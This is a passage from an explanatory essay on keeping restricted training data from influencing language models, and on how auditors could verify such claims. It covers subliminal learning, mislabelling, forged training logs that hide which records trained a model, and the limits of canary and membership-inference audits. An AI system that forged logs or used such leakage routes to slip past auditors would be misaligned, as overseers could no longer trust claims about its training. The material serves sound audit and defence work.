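The ability was unreliable, and the models failed to learn some functions at all. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, and both are now old models. Putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt worked much worse than training on them, but the researchers didn't let the models reason in writing before answering. Current models usually can reason this way, so retrieval probably gives less protection against inference than this comparison suggests.

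*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training data to draw conclusions about examples they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave as if it lived in the 19th century.

### A model that kept its hacking skills

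Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in October 2026, shows how much of a restricted subject a model can still handle after its developer removes data on it. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a finished product.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at hacking as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it released and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security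 material. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

The unfiltered version had improved on K3 by 57 points, and the released model kept about 48 of them, probably because finding and exploiting flaws mostly takes general programming skill, which the permitted data taught. But this isn't a clean test of inference from permitted data, because the reported removal covered only the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever its predecessor had learned about security, and some security material may have escaped the filter. Moonshot also wasn't trying to remove the skill completely. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to extend the frontier of cyber capability with open weights.

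O'Brien and colleagues had more success with biological threats, where they filtered the data from the start of pretraining. Even perfect labels on every security document might not keep a model from learning a broad skill such as hacking, because it could also learn from ordinary code, which isn't secret and which a company can hardly restrict entirely.

A narrow fact is easier to protect. The company could restrict one of the two budgets, just as classification by compilation lets an agency restrict a revealing collection. But someone first has to notice that the two budgets are revealing together, and a million documents form about 500 billion pairs to check.

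### Wrong and missing labels

The salary memo saved in the public folder by mistake is the simplest labelling error. Bob might also paste one line from a restricted plan into a public meeting invitation, which would then contain restricted text without a restricted label.

Suppose the company has a million documents, 100,000 of which should be restricted, and mislabels 1% of each kind.

| Correct label | Marked public | Marked restricted |
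|---|---|---|
| Public (900,000) | 891,000 | 9,000 |
| Restricted (100,000) | 1,000 | 99,000 |

Of the 10,000 errors, 9,000 only withhold data unnecessarily. The other 1,000 put restricted documents into Charlie's training set, where they make up about 0.1% of the total. To have a 90% chance that no restricted document enters the set, the company would need an error rate of about one in a million on its restricted files.

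Secrets repeated across documents are more exposed. If 30 emails discuss the planned layoffs and each independently has a 1% chance of a wrong label, there is a 26% chance that at least one ends up in the public set. Usually it would be a single email, which a model is unlikely to repeat word for word. But labelling errors are often not independent. An automatic labeller that doesn't recognise the project's code name could mark all 30 emails public. Such failures may not raise the average number of errors, but when one happens, the secret appears 30 times in the public set, and repetition made secrets much easier to extract in the experiment by Tan and colleagues.

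Automatic labelling may soon become common in government. The Pentagon's pilot uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. According to Lawrence, an October 2026 memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small deployment within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME would eventually become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which designated officials have historically made.

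It is fair to compare ACME with those officials, and the Air Force has described high error rates in the current manual process. The department doesn't appear to have published an error rate for ACME. A 1% error rate would produce about 1.4 million wrong labels across the department's paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. Josh Wallin, the defense researcher who warned that AI tools could make mistakes faster, also thinks most information isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much. If so, the error rate on the few documents that could do real damage matters more than the overall rate, and a tool could have a low overall rate while failing on those documents.

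Labels on the company's own files also don't cover the data that trained the base model. If someone posted a personnel file on a public website, the base model may have learned it. The company could then exclude every personnel file from the data it uses to train Charlie's model and still give him the contents of that one. Governments have the same problem with leaked documents, because under Executive Order 13526 an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify anything.

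In all these cases, noninterference still holds for the labels the company actually used, but not for the ones it should have used.

### Text written by another model

Suppose Bob's model, trained on public and personnel files, writes 10,000 practice emails for a customer service course. None mentions an employee, so the company labels them public and uses them to train Charlie's model. Changing the personnel files could change Bob's model, then the emails, then the answers from Charlie's model. This breaks noninterference for the whole system, even though the program that trained Charlie's model read only files labeled public.

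A model's synthetic text can reveal which records trained it. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) tests attacks by someone who sees only that text. One attack trains a second model on the synthetic text, and another looks for passages that resemble the target record. Very unusual sequences were harder to detect this way because the model had memorized them but was less likely to generate text resembling them. A restricted plan written in ordinary office prose may therefore be more exposed than a random employee number.

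A filter could catch some such echoes, but models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In one example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a "student" from the same base model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. The student often came to favour owls too.

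A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its answer to a question $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Teacher and student both start with weights $(0, 0)$, and training on personnel files moves the teacher to $(1, 0)$. The student then takes one training step to match the teacher's answer to an unrelated question, $(1, 1)$. The teacher answers 1 and the student 0, so with a squared loss and a step size of 0.1, the student moves to $(0.2, 0.2)$. If Charlie asks the student the personnel question $(1, 0)$, it answers 0.2 instead of 0, although its training included neither that question nor any personnel file.

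In general, let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. One step on question $x$ moves the student by $2\eta(\Delta \cdot x)\,x$. The product of this move with $\Delta$ is

$$2\eta(\Delta \cdot x)^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher's direction, whatever the question is. The argument needs both models to start from the same weights. A student that started at $(0, 3)$ would answer 3 to the unrelated question, and correcting that error would move it to $(-0.4, 2.6)$, which takes its first weight further from the teacher's. Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks under suitable conditions, and found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

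Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require the shared start. They worked mostly with small models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much the animal's probability typically rose in those students.

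| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models occurred but was usually weak. It was more consistent when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on finished text. With that method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

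The company's models would probably be among those more susceptible to subliminal learning, since they share a base model and use adapters. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats. This result contradicts an earlier paper that called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA.

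*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the basic effect with both numbers and chess moves, but found it stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one model. Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

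These experiments show that a reviewer can't clear generated text just by checking that it doesn't mention the secret. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, 40–92% of the effect remained in their smallest models. But nobody in these experiments tried to transmit a confidential record, and a preference for cats is much simpler than a salary table, so they don't show that Charlie could recover Alice's salary from a list of numbers.

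Generated text therefore needs a label that depends on the model that wrote it. Under the high-water-mark rule, everything Bob's model writes is labeled {personnel}, even a parking notice, and asking an official to declassify every such notice would be impractical. It would be better to let Bob choose a working level, as users can in Bell and LaPadula's model. When he writes for the public folder, the assistant would use only the public model, so its text would be public from the start. The company should generate training data for Charlie's model in the same way.

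### Labels that change after training

Suppose Charlie's model was trained in May on a public file about a new factory, and in June the company decides that the file should have been restricted to engineers. The model met the definition in May, but it may no longer meet it if the definition uses the current labels rather than the labels at the time of training.

Wutschitz and colleagues use the current labels and assume that changes take effect immediately. Let $D_U(t)$ be the files that users $U$ may read at time $t$. A model trained at time $s$ on everything they could read then is certain to be safe for them at time $t$ only if

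$$D_U(s) \subseteq D_U(t)$$

The condition still holds if the company has only widened access since training, though the model lacks some files it could now use. It fails if the company has withdrawn access to even one training file. Under this definition, the factory file's new label breaks the guarantee, and the company must retrain the model or stop Charlie from using it. A guarantee tied to the labels on the day of training, such as the one Bhatt and colleagues prove, remains true but no longer matches what the company wants.

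Wutschitz and colleagues warn that the cost of retraining may lead organisations to make changes in batches. If the company retrains every 90 days and restricts files at a steady rate, a newly restricted file influences the old model for another 45 days on average. At ten such files a week, about 130 would build up before each retraining.

A file-sharing mistake can also last much longer in a model than on the file server. Bob might share a salary sheet with the whole company at 9:00 and correct the error at 10:00. If the training program copies the public files at 9:30, the sheet stays in Charlie's model until the next retraining. A short delay between sharing a file and training on it would prevent many such cases.

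Separate adapters make some access changes easy. If Bob leaves human resources, the system can immediately stop using the personnel adapter for him. But separate adapters don't help when a file moves from public to restricted, because the public adapter has already been trained on it.

Replacing a model can also leak information. If the assistant could describe the factory on Monday but not on Tuesday, Charlie can guess that the subject has become sensitive. And if the company had published the weights or let Charlie download them, it could no longer enforce the new label on his copy.

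## How could anyone check a claimed guarantee?

Suppose the company tells an accreditor, the official who decides whether a system may handle restricted data, that the personnel files have no effect on Charlie's answers. The company can support this claim by showing how it built the system and proving that the procedure keeps personnel data away from him, or it can let the accreditor test the finished model. A single answer that depends on the personnel files would refute the claim, but testing can't prove it, because noninterference covers every possible question and version of the files, and a tester can try only some of them.

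### The same weights from different files

An auditor who sees only the toy model's final weight of 3 can't tell whether a high record helped produce it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is general and that even a complete training log may not solve it.

Suppose one batch contains the public record 2 and the personnel record 10. At weight $w$, their gradients add up to

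$$2(w-2) + 2(w-10) = 4w - 24$$

A batch with the public records 5 and 7 gives the same total, so it moves the weight by the same amount. The company could train on the first batch and write the second in its log. Anyone who repeated the logged step would get the right weight. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

In a large model, two different batches rarely match exactly, but they can come close because each step uses an average. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the records' gradients and $b$ the batch size. The chance that a batch's average gradient is at least a distance $r$ from the overall mean is at most

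$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,r^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $b = 10{,}000$ and $r = 0.1$, this is 1%. Two random batches will therefore both be within 0.1 of the mean at least 98% of the time, and so within 0.2 of each other, even if they share no records.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. To hide one record, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the forged weights differed from the real ones by only about $10^{-6}$. They conclude that a company can't use its weights to prove unlearning. An auditor can check only that the company followed a particular procedure.

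For security labels, the auditor has to check how the company selected and ordered the public files, as well as whether the log is truthful. Suppose the company really does train on 5 and 7, but chose them because they have the same effect as 2 and 10. Every file in the log is public, yet the weight depends on the personnel record. If that record had been 12 instead of 10, the company would have chosen 6 and 8.

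### Can an auditor spot a forged log?

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same update. An auditor can check these conditions quickly, and they held at every training step the researchers sampled, including steps that earlier methods had judged forgeable. Baluta's group disagrees with Thudi's mainly about precision. Baluta's group requires an exact match, while Thudi's allows a small difference because computers can round the same calculation differently on each run.

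*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this rounding noise on four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the noise was at most about $10^{-6}$. When a forger had to replace every record in a batch, the forger's errors were at least 10,000 times the noise. But when the forger replaced one record in a batch of 100 and the model used a less precise number format, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. A few personnel files scattered among public ones are therefore easier to hide than batches made up entirely of personnel files.

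The auditor also has to decide how much error to allow. With the right settings, Suliman and colleagues got identical results when they repeated training on the same hardware, but a different graphics chip produced differences of about $10^{-6}$. An auditor who set the limit at $10^{-8}$ after testing one chip would reject a genuine log from the other. A limit can also be too loose. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes forgeries that pass with a limit of $10^{-3}$, which is higher than any of the noise Suliman and colleagues measured.

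Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, for several kinds of model, only a tiny fraction of possible records can imitate a given update. A forger would therefore usually have to invent strange data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. Forging looks easy in the toy model because each record is a single number.

These replies make it harder to pass off a false log as real. But they work only if the auditor has the log, the intermediate weights and the training data, so they don't help someone who has only the final weights.

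### Retraining without the restricted files

The most direct test of a joint model is to train the counterfactual model and compare the two models' answers. This requires at least one more training run. A company willing to do that could give Charlie the counterfactual model instead, and then it wouldn't need to prove anything about the joint one.

One extra run may not be enough, because different seeds also produce different models. Suppose accuracy on a set of questions varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The company then needs about 16 runs with the personnel files and 16 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 0.1-point effect takes about 1,600 of each. Using the same seed doesn't solve the problem, because taking files out changes the batches. Dixit and colleagues also warn that removing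 a whole cluster of data can lead training to a quite different solution.

The comparison is much more precise for separate adapters. The accreditor can replace every personnel file with invented text, rerun the whole pipeline with the same seeds and hardware, and check whether the public adapter is bit-for-bit identical. It will be if personnel data never enters its training and the training program is fully repeatable. If the adapter differs, the company would have to find out which condition failed. A match shows only that this particular replacement had no effect, so the accreditor still needs to inspect the program to cover other possible files.

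### Planted records

A canary is an artificial record that an auditor plants in the training data to test whether the trained model reveals its presence. Older privacy audits required training many models, some with a canary and some without. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, includes a random selection of them, and then guesses from the trained model which ones were included. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) explains that the auditor may skip uncertain cases, and that the result depends on how many guesses the auditor makes and how many are right.

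Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses about canaries that each had a 50% chance of inclusion, and gets 800 right. If training were differentially private with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, each guess would have at most a 73% chance of being right, so a score of 800 would be extremely unlikely. With 95% confidence, the true $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.25. If the company had promised $\varepsilon = 1$, the audit would have found a bug or a false claim.

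The audit gives only a lower bound, which can be far below the guarantee. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 8. The method of Steinke and colleagues showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 3.3, and a later method raised this to 4.7. Agrawal and colleagues reached 6.7 by using each canary's full numerical score rather than a yes-or-no guess. Their auditor sees the noisy gradient at every training step. Their calculation also assumes that the other training data has little effect in the direction of each canary's gradient, an assumption they checked by experiment. An accreditor who can only query the finished model will usually get a weaker bound.

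Audit quality also depends heavily on the choice of canaries, according to *Detectability without Interference* (2026). For the personnel files, the auditor might plant invented salary records and try to detect them from Charlie's account. This could reveal that an adapter had trained on the wrong folder, but not that the model had learned the real pay scale, because the canaries test only for traces of individual records. To test a guarantee for a whole domain in one run, the auditor would need to create many artificial domains and decide at random whether to include each one in the training data.

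### Access advantage

Jayaraman and colleagues propose a test designed for access control. The auditor asks the same question about one domain twice, first logged in as a user with access to that domain, then as a user with access only to other domains. Access advantage is the gap between the two results, and the system passes if the gap is large enough.

One version, the utility gap index, compares the quality of the answers. If $U(q \mid S)$ is the quality of the answer to question $q$ when the system uses the domains in $S$, the index is the average of

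$$|U(q \mid S_i) - U(q \mid S_j)|$$

over questions about $S_i$ and over pairs of domain sets that don't overlap. The researchers suggest that a gap above 0.2 in exact-match accuracy is enough to conclude that access control works. With one permitted domain, the largest gaps were about 0.5, on the SimpleQA questions.

The other version, the domain distinguishability index, uses membership inference. With one domain's adapter switched on, the auditor tries to tell that domain's training records from another domain's. The average AUC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, depending on the dataset, model and attack. Jayaraman and colleagues consider this the better measure, because the utility gap can be small even when access control works.

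A high utility gap shows that the domains behave differently, but it doesn't show that restricted data has no influence. Suppose Bob's account answers 70% of personnel questions correctly and Charlie's answers 10%. The gap is 0.6, which passes easily. But if a model that had never seen the personnel files would answer only 2% correctly, Charlie is getting 80 extra correct answers per 1,000 questions from files he may not read. The utility gap misses this because it compares Charlie's answers with Bob's, whereas noninterference requires comparing them with the answers Charlie would get from the model that had never seen the files.

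The absolute value in the formula also hides swapped adapters. If the company accidentally gave Bob the engineering adapter and Alice the personnel adapter, the gaps would be just as large as in the correct system. The distinguishability index would reveal the mistake, because personnel records would no longer be identifiable as training data through Bob's account.

But that index can miss a small leak. Suppose the engineering adapter was accidentally trained on one of 1,000 personnel records. The leaked record appears in only 0.1% of the pairs of engineering and personnel records that the AUC compares, so a perfect AUC of 1 could fall to 0.999 at worst, which rounds to 1.00.

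A low score doesn't prove a leak either. On news articles, with two permitted domains, the gap in exact-match accuracy for the eight-billion-parameter model was 0.03 for averaged adapters, 0.04 for merged ones and 0.24 for an adapter trained on both domains. The averaged and merged adapters scored lower because the permitted adapters interfered with each other, not because of a leak. Both indexes are useful for detecting gross errors, such as a server that ignores permissions and uses the same adapter for everyone.

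### Can membership inference prove what a model trained on?

Copyright holders have a related problem when they want to prove that a company trained a model on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership inference can't provide this proof. A convincing test must rarely flag a model that wasn't trained on the work. Measuring how often that happens would require versions of the model trained without the work, which outsiders can't produce. Comparing the model's predictions on the work with its predictions on newer texts doesn't settle the question, because the model may predict older writing better for other reasons.

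Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often mistake close neighbours of a training record for training records. They conclude that the attacks can identify a group of similar records the model has memorized, but not which exact record it trained on. A company accused on such evidence could cite these false alarms in court. It might also produce a forged training log that omits the disputed record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines this defence.

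Zhang and colleagues also accept canaries, watermarked data and extracted text as evidence. A random canary works because the auditor knows how a model not trained on it would behave. Suppose the auditor picks one of a million equally plausible codes at random and plants it in the personnel files. A model unaffected by those files has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking that code above all the others.

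An accreditor is in a better position than a copyright holder because it can require canaries before training starts. It also doesn't need to identify which personnel record affected Charlie's answers, since noninterference forbids all of them from affecting those answers. But it must rule out a similar public file as the cause.

### Evidence about the training run

To show that no personnel file entered training, the company can keep a log of the weights and the batch used at each step. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced to show that someone had trained a model, uses this kind of log. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using such logs to check that a developer trained on no other dataset. It notes that checking every step means repeating the training, and that companies may not want to reveal their intermediate weights.

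Checking a random sample of steps takes less computation but could miss a small violation. If 100 of 100,000 steps used personnel files and the auditor repeats 1,000 steps chosen at random, the sample has about a 37% chance of missing all 100.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, meaning any protocol that convinces a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. One method has the developer commit to a random seed in advance. If the developer also fixes its list of public files and the seed determines their order, it can't later arrange those files to imitate personnel data. Another method helps an auditor check whether a given record was in the training data, because models temporarily overfit to data they have just been trained on. The paper's checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning,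 but that doesn't prove they would catch a new one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could let the company prove that it trained correctly without showing the auditor its weights or data. The company would first publish a cryptographic commitment to its training program, data and weights, which hides them but prevents the company from changing them later. It would then prove that running the program on the data produces those weights.

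Zero-knowledge proofs of training are still too slow for large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a 100,000-step run, the length of VaultGemma's, would take almost three years to prove. The paper also reports that proving a developer trained with differential privacy can take around 100 hours, even on a standard dataset of small images. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to unlearning and includes defences against forging.

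Liang and colleagues' own system handles much larger models because it proves only the finished model's loss, not the training. The company commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the company proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. An accreditor could use such a proof to get trustworthy canary scores from a model whose weights are secret. But it would still be a test of a finished model and wouldn't show which files the model was trained on.

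Attested hardware can also provide evidence. A processor runs the training program in a protected area and signs a statement that identifies the program, the input files and the resulting weights. This doesn't require a mathematical proof of every multiplication, so model size is less of an obstacle. But the accreditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. The signature shows which program ran, but someone still has to establish that this program keeps restricted data out.

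### What an accreditor could accept

An accreditor should not conclude from any set of passed tests that noninterference holds for a joint model that Charlie can use. The company has trained the model on personnel files, and a passed test shows only that the test did not detect their effects. Under the high-water-mark rule, the accreditor could still approve the model for people cleared for all its training data.

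Officials could also approve a declassification based on differential privacy if they accept the $\varepsilon$ and the privacy unit. They would then need the mathematical proof, evidence that the company ran the private training program with the stated noise, and a canary audit to look for bugs. Thudi and colleagues similarly argue that a guarantee about an unlearning algorithm is useful only if the company actually used that algorithm.

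An accreditor could reasonably accept a claim of strict noninterference for separate adapters. The accreditor would need a fixed list of the files behind each adapter, the seeds and settings, and a base model trained only on data that every user may see. It could then retrain the public adapter and compare the result with the company's copy bit by bit, which takes far less compute than retraining a large model and checks every training step rather than a sample.

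The accreditor would also have to inspect the program that selects and combines adapters, where leaks like the cluster gate's can occur. To check that inspection, the accreditor could replace the personnel files and repeat Charlie's questions with the same seeds. After approval, canaries in the live system could reveal mistakes, such as an update that connects Charlie's account to the wrong adapter. Any change to an adapter, the selection program or its settings would need a new check, because the earlier evidence applies only to the version the accreditor examined.
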